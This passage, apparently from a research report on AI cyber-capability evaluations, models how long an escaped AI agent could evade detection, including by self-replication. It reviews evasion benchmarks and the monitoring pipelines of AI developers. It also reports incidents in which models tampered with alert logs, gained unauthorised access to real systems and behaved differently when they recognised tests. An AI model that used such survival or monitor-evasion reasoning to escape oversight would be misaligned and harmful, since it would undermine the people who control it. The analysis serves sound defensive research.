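Suppose the defender takes ten hours on average to notice an intruder (λ = 0.1) and four hours to contain it (R = 4). We can use real run times for T. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the system's fastest run broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network where nobody responds, in 5.3 hours. Its median run took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). With these values, a 5.3-hour attack has a 0.88 chance of finishing before containment,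 and a 15.4-hour attack has a 0.32 chance. For a system that has to survive for 30 days, T is 720 hours.

| Detection rate per hour (λ) | Average wait for detection | 5.3-hour attack | 15.4-hour attack | 30 days of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 hours | 0.88 | 0.32 | practically 0 |
| 0.01 | about 4 days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.0008 |
| 0.001 | about 6 weeks | above 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

The detection rates and response delay in the table are invented. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reviews the research on AI systems that keep an attack going and move between machines without human direction, and finds no independent measurements of how detectable they are. It calls the research in this area the thinnest of the five areas it covers. The table therefore shows how the quantities relate, but doesn't predict what would happen on a real network.

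In a short attack, speed can replace stealth. An agent that cuts its time from 15.4 to 5.3 hours raises its chance of avoiding detection from 0.32 to 0.88 without becoming any quieter. To get the same improvement at the slower speed, it would have to cut its detection rate to about a ninth of the original. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes a similar statement from the AI Security Institute (AISI) that an attacker would need to "avoid or outpace" any detection or responding team. However, 5.3 hours was the best of 12 runs, and an agent can't choose to have its best run.

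Continued operation is different because working faster doesn't shorten the 30 days (720 hours) that a system has to survive. A slow response from defenders barely helps the system either. If λ is 0.01 and defenders take two days to contain it instead of four hours, its chance of lasting the month is still only about 0.001. For a system in one place to have an even chance, defenders would have to take 43 days on average to notice it. An agent could therefore be very good at quick break-ins and still have almost no chance of lasting a month.

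### Testing the assumptions

The constant detection rate is unrealistic. An agent is probably much easier to detect while it is breaking in than after it has settled. If the rate is 0.1 per hour for the first ten hours and 0.0005 after that, the chance of lasting 30 days is about 0.26, whereas a constant rate of 0.1 makes it practically zero. The rate could also rise over time as logs accumulate, defenders learn what to look for, and someone checks the monthly cloud bill.

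Detection rates also differ between networks, so the average rate understates an agent's chance of surviving. Suppose half of all networks detect intruders at a rate of 0.1 per hour and nobody watches the other half. At the average rate of 0.05, an agent would have practically no chance of lasting a month. But an agent that lands on a network at random has roughly a 50% chance, because it would almost certainly be caught on a watched network and would survive on an unwatched one. An agent that can recognise and choose unwatched networks has a better chance still.

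One detection might not end an agent's operation, because a security team might cancel one stolen account and overlook another. If only one detection in ten leads to complete removal, a detection rate of 0.01 has the effect of a rate of 0.001, and the chance of lasting 30 days rises from under 0.001 to 0.49. In the model, adapting this well to responders helps an agent as much as being ten times harder to detect. It would help less in practice, because a team that has found an intruder once will search more thoroughly afterwards.

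The assumption that there are no copies elsewhere has the largest effect. Suppose defenders detect each copy at a rate of 0.01 per hour and, for simplicity, remove it immediately. Suppose also that each copy produces another at a rate of 0.02 per hour, or once every 50 hours on average. The standard formula for populations that grow and shrink this way gives a chance of about 0.50 that at least one copy is running after 30 days. Without copying, the chance was under 0.001.

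Qu and colleagues write the condition for persistence as λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that new copies appear faster than defenders remove existing ones. In this simple model, the condition is necessary for indefinite survival but doesn't guarantee it, because defenders might remove the first copy before it has produced another. If copying is twice as fast as removal, a line that starts with one copy dies out half the time, and a line that starts with five dies out about 3% of the time. A system that is easy to detect but spreads quickly enough could therefore outlast a stealthier one that stays in one place.

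The formula also assumes that defenders find each copy independently. Real copies resemble each other, and a defender who has studied one could search for the rest, so the removal rate might rise sharply after the first discovery. However, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* points out that spreading activity over many short-lived machines can mean that each machine shows only part of the attack. Each copy also needs money or stolen computing power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that once an AI system can replicate reliably, measures such as shutting down servers become ineffective. That would follow if copying stayed ahead of removal, but nobody has measured whether it would do so against defenders who cooperate.

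### Do undefended tests overstate the danger?

Some experts think that high scores on static targets overstate the danger because real defenders would intervene. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a group of experts who consider catastrophic loss of control implausible, partly because they expect monitoring to identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. The AI Security Institute made a narrower point in April 2026, when it called its undefended networks easier targets than real ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that even the stronger results on Zero Energy gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

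The model supports this view when the defenders are good. If they notice an intruder within an hour on average and contain it within another hour, the chance of completing a 5.3-hour attack falls from 0.88 to just over 0.01. But this assumes a good team would detect an AI agent that quickly.

The opposing view is that the scores don't overstate the danger much, because many real targets are barely watched. Some of Haigh's remarks support this view. He said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He was discussing security in general and didn't say how many companies have nobody reading their alerts. But he advised organisations to monitor continuously and to take offline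 any internet-facing systems they can't monitor, which suggests that such gaps are fairly common.

Haigh's two statements are compatible because one is about a capable team and the other is about the weakest networks. An attacker who wants a particular company's secrets has to deal with that company's defenders, but an escaped system can run on any suitable computer, so the weakest networks matter much more to it. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that control by cloud companies and governments would affect how common self-sustaining agents are, but not whether they exist. This is plausible, although they offer no data on how many places would remain open to such an agent. A large model's need for specialised hardware could rule out most of the poorly watched places.

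Static scores might also hide an agent's ability to evade detection. AISI noted in July 2026 that its simulated networks still carried no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent in such a test has no reason to be quiet, so a noisy run doesn't show that it can't be quiet. Time and cost limits can even favour noise. Suppose an agent could cut its detection rate from 0.1 to 0.025 by working quietly and taking twice as long, 30.8 hours instead of 15.4. Its chance of finishing before containment would rise from 0.32 to 0.51. On a static target, the quiet approach would earn the same point at about twice the cost, and with a 24-hour limit it would earn nothing.

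AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI points to the original research that the models carried out during the attack, and Help Net Security adds that better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. None of this is evidence that the models have an unmeasured ability to evade detection. It is just as possible that models trained and graded on static targets have never learned to do so, since nothing rewarded them for it.

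A tester could distinguish these explanations by running the same agent on the same network in two sets of trials, penalizing alerts only in the second. If the agent then triggered far fewer alerts and succeeded about as often, it had an ability that the original score didn't measure. If it kept triggering alerts, or avoided them but stopped succeeding, it probably lacked the skill, provided that it had understood the penalty and had enough time to work slowly.

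## Tests of evasion as a separate skill

A few tests penalise detection. An agent has to complete a short task without setting off the system's fixed detector, a security program whose rules don't change during the test. These tests are easy to repeat, and they come closer than Cybench or WebArena to measuring stealth separately from other skills.

### Google DeepMind's tests in 2025

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that security tests for AI models focused heavily on exploiting software flaws and often overlooked evasion and persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in).

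An attack passes through several stages, from studying the target to stealing or damaging something. The Google DeepMind team reasoned that AI increases the danger most if it makes an expensive stage cheap. To find the expensive stages, the researchers studied records of past breaches and asked experts for cost estimates. They also analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Some attackers had already asked for help analysing EDR software, so the concern about evasion had some basis in practice.

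They then tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private capture-the-flag tasks from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. The model could run up to 30 commands per task and solved 11 of the 50. Its success rate was highest in operational security, at 40%, which covers avoiding discovery and identification, and adapting. It scored 30% at writing malicious software, 11.11% at reconnaissance and 6.25% at exploiting vulnerabilities.

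These percentages fit 6 tasks solved out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16, which add up to 11 out of 50. If that reading is right, the 40% is very imprecise, since 6 successes in 15 could come from a true success rate between about 16% and 68%. Rodriguez and colleagues also suggest that the score was high because these tasks relied less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands, so the model may not be especially good at hiding. They conclude that it could be moderately effective at helping attackers keep their access undetected, which seems a lot to infer from about six solved tasks.

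Gemini 2.0 Flash is far behind current models, and its scores are now mostly of historical interest. Evasion was its best category but is the worst in the newer results, which makes those results more surprising.

### Irregular's three test suites

In September 2026 Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on three suites of tests. One suite, the Atomic Challenges, consists of short tasks with one objective each, in three domains. Network attack simulation involves mapping and attacking a small simulated network. Vulnerability research and exploitation involves finding flaws in code and writing programs that use them. The third domain is evasion, which Irregular described in 2025 as carrying out a task while avoiding detection by monitoring systems such as EDR software.

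The scoring works much as it does in Cybench, with a hidden flag and a limited number of interactions. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* explains that Irregular keeps the designs private so that models can't memorise solutions. This is a good reason, but the privacy also means outsiders can't check how sensitive the detectors are, or whether an alert ends the run, hides the flag or does something else.

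The second suite, Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, tests whole operations. Irregular says it takes a real incident, works out which decisions the attacker faced, and builds a new simulated corporate network that poses similar ones. The agent has to choose between routes, keep track of what it has done and recover from mistakes. The networks also contain simulated employees whom the agent can try to deceive, and monitoring tools that respond to its actions, so CyScenarioBench is a partial exception to the rule that benchmarks use static targets. However, Irregular mentions no team that investigates alerts, so the tools are probably closer to automated blocking than to incident response. Irregular acknowledges that its simulations can't perfectly reproduce how real defences behave.

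The remaining suite, FrontierCyber, uses real products as targets. Irregular rates each challenge's predicted difficulty as Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. Some challenges require the agent's access to survive a restart of the device, which is a simple form of persistence. The suite doesn't yet include stealth. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* mentions "detection pressure", under which an agent would have to avoid specified alerts and logs, only as a possible addition.

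Irregular reports these results for the two models:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The largest improvement was on FrontierCyber. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. The difficulty labels are only rough guides, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the challenges Irregular expected to be harder. But Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a common browser, which is strong evidence of skill regardless of how the challenges are labelled.

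Astra succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 CyScenarioBench scenarios, and its average success rate more than doubled, although the simulated networks contain monitoring tools and its evasion score barely changed. Either those tools seldom stop an agent, or better planning made up for being detected. Irregular could settle this by reporting how many runs the monitoring tools interrupted.

OpenAI gave its most serious warning about Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Neither condition mentions remaining undetected. A model could therefore meet the first condition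 without being any stealthier than its predecessors, and judging by Irregular's figures, Astra may have done so.

### The evasion score since GPT-5.2-Codex

Irregular had tested several earlier OpenAI models on the same three domains, so more than one comparison is possible. Its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex has the earliest figures, followed by its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, also by Irregular, adds scores for GPT-5.5 and an earlier set for GPT-5.6 Sol.

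| Model | Network attack simulation | Vulnerability research and exploitation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, earlier assessment | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, comparison with Astra | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

All six evasion scores lie between 49% and 56%. Over the same series, scores in the other two domains rose by about 20 points. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex solved no scenarios, while Astra averaged a 59% success rate.

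The table has two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 4 to 6 points lower in every domain the second time, either by chance or because Irregular had changed something about the test. Since scores can vary this much, Astra's 6-point lead in network attacks is weak evidence of progress, especially as GPT-5.5 had already scored 100%. Its 15-point lead in vulnerability research is better evidence, though it shrinks to 9 points if we use GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier score.

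Irregular also changed the harness. It ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own coding tool with up to 1,000 tool calls per run, but had run GPT-5.2-Codex in Irregular's own agent software. Every model in the table comes from OpenAI, so the flat scores might reflect how that company trains its models. Scores for Claude or Gemini models on the same tasks would help show whether the pattern is general.

### Possible explanations for the flat score

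The simplest explanation is that there are too few tasks to measure a modest change. Irregular reports 22 Atomic Challenges but doesn't say how many test evasion or how often it repeated each one. If there were seven evasion tasks, with ten attempts at each and about an even chance of success on every attempt, the measured difference between two models could easily be off by 17 points in either direction. Astra might then be considerably better or worse at evasion than GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the whole series, because it would have to obscure a substantial rise in several separate measurements.

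Some of the tasks might also be too hard for any of these models. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once and averaged 100% in the other two domains, so the two it never solved must be evasion tasks. If every task counts equally, there must be at least five evasion tasks, because with only four, two of them at zero, Astra's average couldn't exceed 50%, and it was 52%. If there are five, Astra must have succeeded in about 87% of its attempts at the other three, and if there are eight, in about 69% of its attempts at the other six. The 52% average could therefore combine tasks that Astra nearly always solves with tasks that it never does.

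But the two tasks probably aren't impossible, because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 22 challenges at least once in the earlier assessment. Irregular doesn't say whether both assessments used the same 22 challenges. If they did, Astra never solved two tasks that weaker models sometimes solved. That could be bad luck, since a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. Success rates for each task, with the number of attempts, would show whether Astra was unlucky or had become worse at particular tasks.

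A model might also fail because it refuses to try. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Irregular's earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol left out the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the released product. The Astra assessment doesn't specify whether Irregular did the same. Even if it did, removing separate safeguards wouldn't necessarily remove any reluctance that OpenAI had trained into the model.

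Astra is unlikely to have refused tasks widely, since it scored 100% in two domains that also involve attacks. Selective refusal is more plausible, because OpenAI trained Astra to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorised scope, and evasion tasks require getting around a security system. In one OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs instead of doing its assigned task, and Astra never did. A model with that training might refuse an evasion task but still write an exploit. Selective refusal could explain Astra's two unsolved tasks, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored about the same. Irregular could check by counting refusals in the transcripts, or by testing a version of Astra without the refusal training.

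Incentives also matter, but probably less here than on a static target, because an agent that is told to avoid detection and loses the point when it is detected has a clear reason to be quiet. But if the instructions mention the detector only vaguely, some agents may fail because they didn't realise they had to be careful. Running the same tasks with an explicit warning would be an easy way to check.

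The remaining possibility is that evasion is a separate skill, and that these models haven't improved at it much. One reason to expect this is that an agent whose exploit is faulty usually sees an error message and can try again, while an agent that has set off an alarm may get no sign of it. Another is that developers can automatically reward a model for a working exploit during training, whereas rewarding stealth requires a realistic detector and a decision about which alerts matter. Irregular's comments in two papers also support the idea. *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved every Atomic Challenge, but still lists operational security among the obstacles to using the model's abilities in real attacks. *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* expresses a similar doubt about settings where avoiding detection is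 critical.

### Separating stealth from technical skill

Even a perfectly measured score of 52% wouldn't be a pure measure of stealth, because an agent can fail an evasion task without being detected. It may simply not manage the technical work. The success rate on such a task is

s = c × u

where c is the chance that the agent completes the technical work, and u is the chance that it stays undetected when it does complete it.

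The value of s can stay flat while c and u both change. Suppose, for illustration, that c equals each model's score in vulnerability research, which is 0.85 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.00 for Astra. Then u would be 0.51 / 0.85 = 0.60 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Astra. On these assumptions, Astra would be somewhat worse at staying hidden but would make up for it with greater technical skill. If instead the technical part of the evasion tasks is easy for both models, c is close to 1 for both and their stealth is about equal.

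The most useful additional experiment would be to run the same evasion tasks with the detector switched off. The success rate in those runs would estimate c, and dividing the original score by that rate would estimate u. If Astra succeeded almost every time without the detector, detection would account for nearly all of its original failures. If it still succeeded only 55% of the time, the tasks would be hard for some other reason, and the flat score would be little evidence about evasion. Human experts could also attempt the tasks with the detector on, since a score of 52% would be weak if professionals managed 95% but strong if they managed 40%.

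Irregular has begun to treat stealth as a distinct part of a task's difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a system for rating attack scenarios, in which experts score six capabilities, including operational security, and judge how hard each would be for a person. They score five of these at every step and combine the scores with the formula

step score = ln(Σ exp(cᵢ) − (n − 1))

where each cᵢ is the score for one capability and n is the number of capabilities, in this case five. The sixth, planning, counts once for the whole scenario. The hardest capability dominates the result. In Irregular's example, a step with a score of 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security comes out at 3.2. If the exploit scores 7 and operational security scores 4, the combined score is only about 7.05, so the need to stay hidden adds almost nothing.

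This may be reasonable for human attackers, but Irregular's test results suggest that the order of difficulty is different for AI models. Astra completed all the vulnerability tasks and succeeded in about half of its attempts at evasion. A detector that seems to a person to make a scenario only slightly harder might make it much harder for Astra, and the scale would not reflect this. But Irregular reports the score for each capability alongside the total, so a tester could still look for runs that fail at the steps where stealth matters.

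### What a fixed detector cannot test

Even with all of these experiments, the tests would cover only part of what an intruder faces, because a fixed detector doesn't investigate, learn between attempts or adapt its response to what the agent has done. Irregular describes only the network simulations, not the evasion tasks, as testing whether an agent can react to changing circumstances.

This makes some evasion tasks easier than they would be in practice. Irregular also counts challenges solved at least once, and Cybench reports best-of-three scores, so neither measure accounts for failed attempts that could have alerted a defender.

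If any alert counts as failure, a fixed detector can also be stricter than a real defence, because a real team might dismiss the alert. The 52% could therefore overstate or understate how often Astra would escape notice, depending on whether the real defenders are better or worse than the detector.

EDR Evasion, one of OpenAI's simulated-network scenarios for GPT-5.3-Codex, notified the model when it had triggered an alert. In one case, after being notified, the model found a password that the testers had left exposed by mistake, used it to tamper with the record of alerts, and completed its mission. This shows some ability to adapt after being caught, which a simple evasion score doesn't capture. But nobody responded to the alert by trying to remove the model. A security team might have cut off its access before it found the password, or noticed that the alerts were disappearing.

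The same limit applies to tests in which the agent attacks a protected target. *PACEbench*, a benchmark for AI hacking, includes a category in which the agent has to exploit vulnerabilities despite cyber defences. These defences can stop an attack, and getting past them takes real skill, but they don't track the agent through the network afterwards. If Irregular adds detection pressure to FrontierCyber, that will also be a substantial improvement, because the agent would have to find new flaws in real products without setting off alerts. Whether it could continue after an alert would depend on how Irregular designed the test, and the simplest design for a repeatable benchmark is to end the run.

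## Evaluations that place a monitor over the agent

When a detector raises an alert, the tester can end the run, pause the agent, deduct points or log the alert for later, and each choice makes the same task a different test. The detector can be a program with fixed rules, but developers now often use a language model, which can be more capable. It reads the agent's commands, and sometimes its written reasoning, so it can flag what the agent seems to be trying to do as well as particular commands.

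### Reading the record, stopping the run and charging for alerts

If the monitor reads the record only after the run, the agent works as it would on a static target. The tester learns whether the transcript contains evidence of misbehaviour and whether the monitor finds it, but not whether anybody would have found it in time to stop it. Anthropic began a review of this kind on July 23, 2026, and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The earliest cases dated from April. Such a review is useful as an audit, but a three-month delay would give an intruder enough time to complete most attacks.

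Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators struggle with the volume of records agents produce, and that the tools they use to inspect those records make mistakes and need evaluation too.

A monitor that can stop the run lets the tester measure how far the agent gets before it is stopped, and how often the monitor interrupts honest work. But a stopped run reveals little about what else the agent could have done. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, had this problem when they ran an automated attack program on a simulated company network of eight computers, protected by a commercial EDR product, Microsoft Defender XDR. In early trials, the product locked accounts, isolated computers and stopped the attacker's actions so quickly that several runs in a row produced almost no data. Alerts left over from previous runs had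 raised the computers' risk scores, which made the product intervene sooner.

Prinos and Brush cleared the alerts between runs. This suited their aim of comparing defensive settings, but it erased the defence's record of earlier attacks. They also found that the product's automatic behaviour varied during the test period, so two identical attacks could get different results. A tester who wants to know both whether the defence works and what the attacker can do has to repeat the task with the monitor prevented from intervening.

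The tester can also let the run continue and subtract points for each alert:

score = success − c × (number of alerts)

where success is 1 or 0 and c is the price of an alert. This rewards stealth directly, but the ranking depends heavily on the price. Suppose a noisy agent succeeds in 90% of runs and causes five alerts per run, while a quiet one succeeds in 50% and causes one alert in every two runs. The noisy agent scores higher on average if c is below about 0.09, and the quiet agent scores higher if c is above that. No price is obviously right, since an alert costs an intruder nothing where nobody reads it and may cost it everything elsewhere. It's safer to report success and alerts separately.

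The nearest published equivalent penalises wrong answers and some searches rather than detection. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested agents on Boss of the SOC, a contest about investigating a past attack by searching logs. A wrong answer reveals a hint, and each hint lowers the points for a later correct answer. They also counted some of the agent's searches against a budget and stopped any run that exceeded it. They didn't tell the agents about the budget, so the agents couldn't deliberately limit their searches to stay within it.

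They also tested agents on Cybench and rescored recorded runs under a tighter budget. DeepSeek v4 Flash's success rate fell from 86.4% with a limit of $2.10 per attempt to 76.1% with a limit of $0.80. A tester could similarly rescore old hacking runs for alerts, but that would only show how many alerts the agents happened to trigger. To measure how well agents can avoid alerts, the tester has to tell them beforehand that alerts will count against them. A low alert count alone would still not be evidence of stealth, because an agent may have refused the task, as Claude Fable 5 did in all 117 of its Cybench attempts before using any tools.

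### What a catch rate depends on

If a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs, it may be good enough to catch a careful agent too. But the agent may just be clumsy and leave evidence that any monitor would find. Or it may be able to hide but have no reason to, because nobody told it about the monitor and an alert has no consequences for it.

A 90% catch rate can come from a mixture of blatant and careful runs. If 80% of the harmful runs are blatant, and the monitor catches all of those but only half of the careful ones, its catch rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the agents are careful every time, the rate falls to 50%, even though the monitor has not changed.

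OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which GPT-5, reading agents' logs after the run, caught about 98% of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task) but missed subtle cases. Detection rates for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, were 71% to 81%. All the sandbagging cases were synthetic, so it isn't clear whether those rates would hold for a model that underperformed of its own accord.

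Testers can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. They can compare monitors by having several read the same transcripts, and compare agents by running several under the same monitor. Penalizing alerts in only half of the runs and comparing the two halves, as suggested earlier for undefended networks, would show whether the agents lacked a reason to hide.

### False alarms

A catch rate also says nothing about honest runs. Three figures describe a monitor's performance:

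- The true-positive rate (TPR), or catch rate, is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest runs that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful.

If p is the share of all runs that are harmful,

precision = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

Take 10,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so its precision is about 8%. Someone who reads every alert will find that eleven out of twelve are mistakes, even though both of the monitor's error rates look respectable. The same monitor performs very differently if harmful runs are more or less common:

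| Harmful runs in 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 100 | 0.9% |

Tests tend to contain a high share of bad runs because designers need many of them to measure a detector's performance. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), for example, tests a detector that looks for failures by customer-service agents, not misconduct. In the test data, 87% of runs were failures, and the detector's precision was close to 0.97 or higher. At a setting that catches 63.2% of failures and flags 10% of good runs, precision would drop to 0.25 if 5% of real runs failed, and to 0.06 if 1% did, by the paper's calculation.

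Monitors can have poor precision even on test data. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms from mainstream safety monitors were raised on safe runs. In the study that OpenTools describes, AI auditors raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. In both cases, precision would probably be lower in ordinary use, where misbehaviour is presumably rarer.

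*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets the false-positive rate by how many alerts people can review. A team that can read 50 false alarms per 10,000 runs has to choose a threshold that flags no more than about 0.5% of honest runs, and accept the resulting catch rate. Some monitors can't be set that finely. If a monitor scores runs from 1 to 10 and gives 3% of honest runs a 10, even the strictest threshold produces about 300 false alarms per 10,000 runs.

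Company security teams face much heavier alert loads. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of network alert logs from real security operations centres, in which analysts received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of these, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were associated with true attacks. At one minute per alert, even the lower volume would keep 50 people busy for an eight-hour shift. These figures count single events, and one attack can cause many of them, so they aren't directly comparable with a count of whole runs. They do suggest that an intruder can set off an alert and still go unnoticed, at least for a while. Prinos and Brush also cite a survey which found that analysts spend more than a quarter of their time on false positives.

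### How developers monitor their own agents

OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring in 2026 after limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for long periods. Its earlier safeguards checked one action at a time, and models can sometimes evade such checks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence produces a result the user would not have approved. The new monitor reads the entire run so far and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

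OpenAI tested this monitor by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill, which did nothing only because it timed out. A stricter judge might have called that a serious miss, so a catch rate also depends on who decides what counts as harmful. The comparison is also rough because the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a rerun. OpenAI describes the first version of the monitor as deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often, but its post doesn't include a false-positive rate.

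OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the four layers the system had by late October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, low-compute classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity, with a low threshold for flagging them. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the post, explains that for sensitive work a further automated stage compares the transcript with network logs before it alerts a person.

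Layered monitoring can reduce false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the classifiers catch 99% of harmful runs and flag 10% of honest ones, and that the reviewer catches 95% of the harmful runs it sees and flags 2% of the honest ones. With 10 harmful runs in 10,000, the reviewer reads about 1,009 runs and flags about 9 harmful and 20 honest ones. Precision is about 32%, compared with 8% for the single monitor. The gain is smaller if both layers tend to make the same mistakes.

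OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers didn't flag. Developers can't count misses directly outside a test, so this is a sensible way to look for them. If OpenAI sampled by run and the classifiers had missed ten harmful runs, the chance that the sample included at least one would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With a hundred misses, it would be above 99%. The sample should therefore expose a common blind spot fairly quickly, but could easily miss a rare one.

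The reviewer checks training runs of OpenAI's leading models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without the classifiers screening them first. These checks happen at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If checks came exactly every 30 minutes, an agent that started a ten-minute harmful action at a random moment would have a two-in-three chance of finishing before the next check.

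A monitor's coverage also matters. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful runs it watches will catch only 45% of all harmful runs if it watches half of them. The July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluations where, the company acknowledged, its misalignment monitors weren't active. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

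OpenAI then replayed the recorded behaviour from that attack with its current monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The replay is good evidence that the monitors would now catch the same attack, but weaker evidence that they would catch a new kind of incident, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring knowing what had gone wrong, and recorded agents can't react to being watched. A real case in September, which the monitors flagged within 15 minutes, is some evidence that they also work on new incidents.

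Anthropic made similar changes after its own incidents and announced them in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists real-time monitoring, hardened sandboxes (isolated environments) and stricter controls on training. Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe, and that improving monitoring gets harder as models advance.

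Outside checks of these safeguards are only beginning. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developers. OpenAI can ask the assessors to leave confidential information out of their published reports, but not to omit a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

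### When the agent recognises the test

One advantage of monitoring real work over testing is that the agent has less reason to think the situation is staged. A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, so the test may overstate or understate how often the model misbehaves. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring during training and use as a complement to fixed tests.

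Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested whether six models heed warnings they come across during a long task, and compared the results with similar decisions in real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The obvious worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they think somebody is watching.

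In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. When a model correctly guessed that it was supposed to respect the warning, it did so 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the text, it respected the warning 22.8% of the time, since an agent that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted trick will ignore it.

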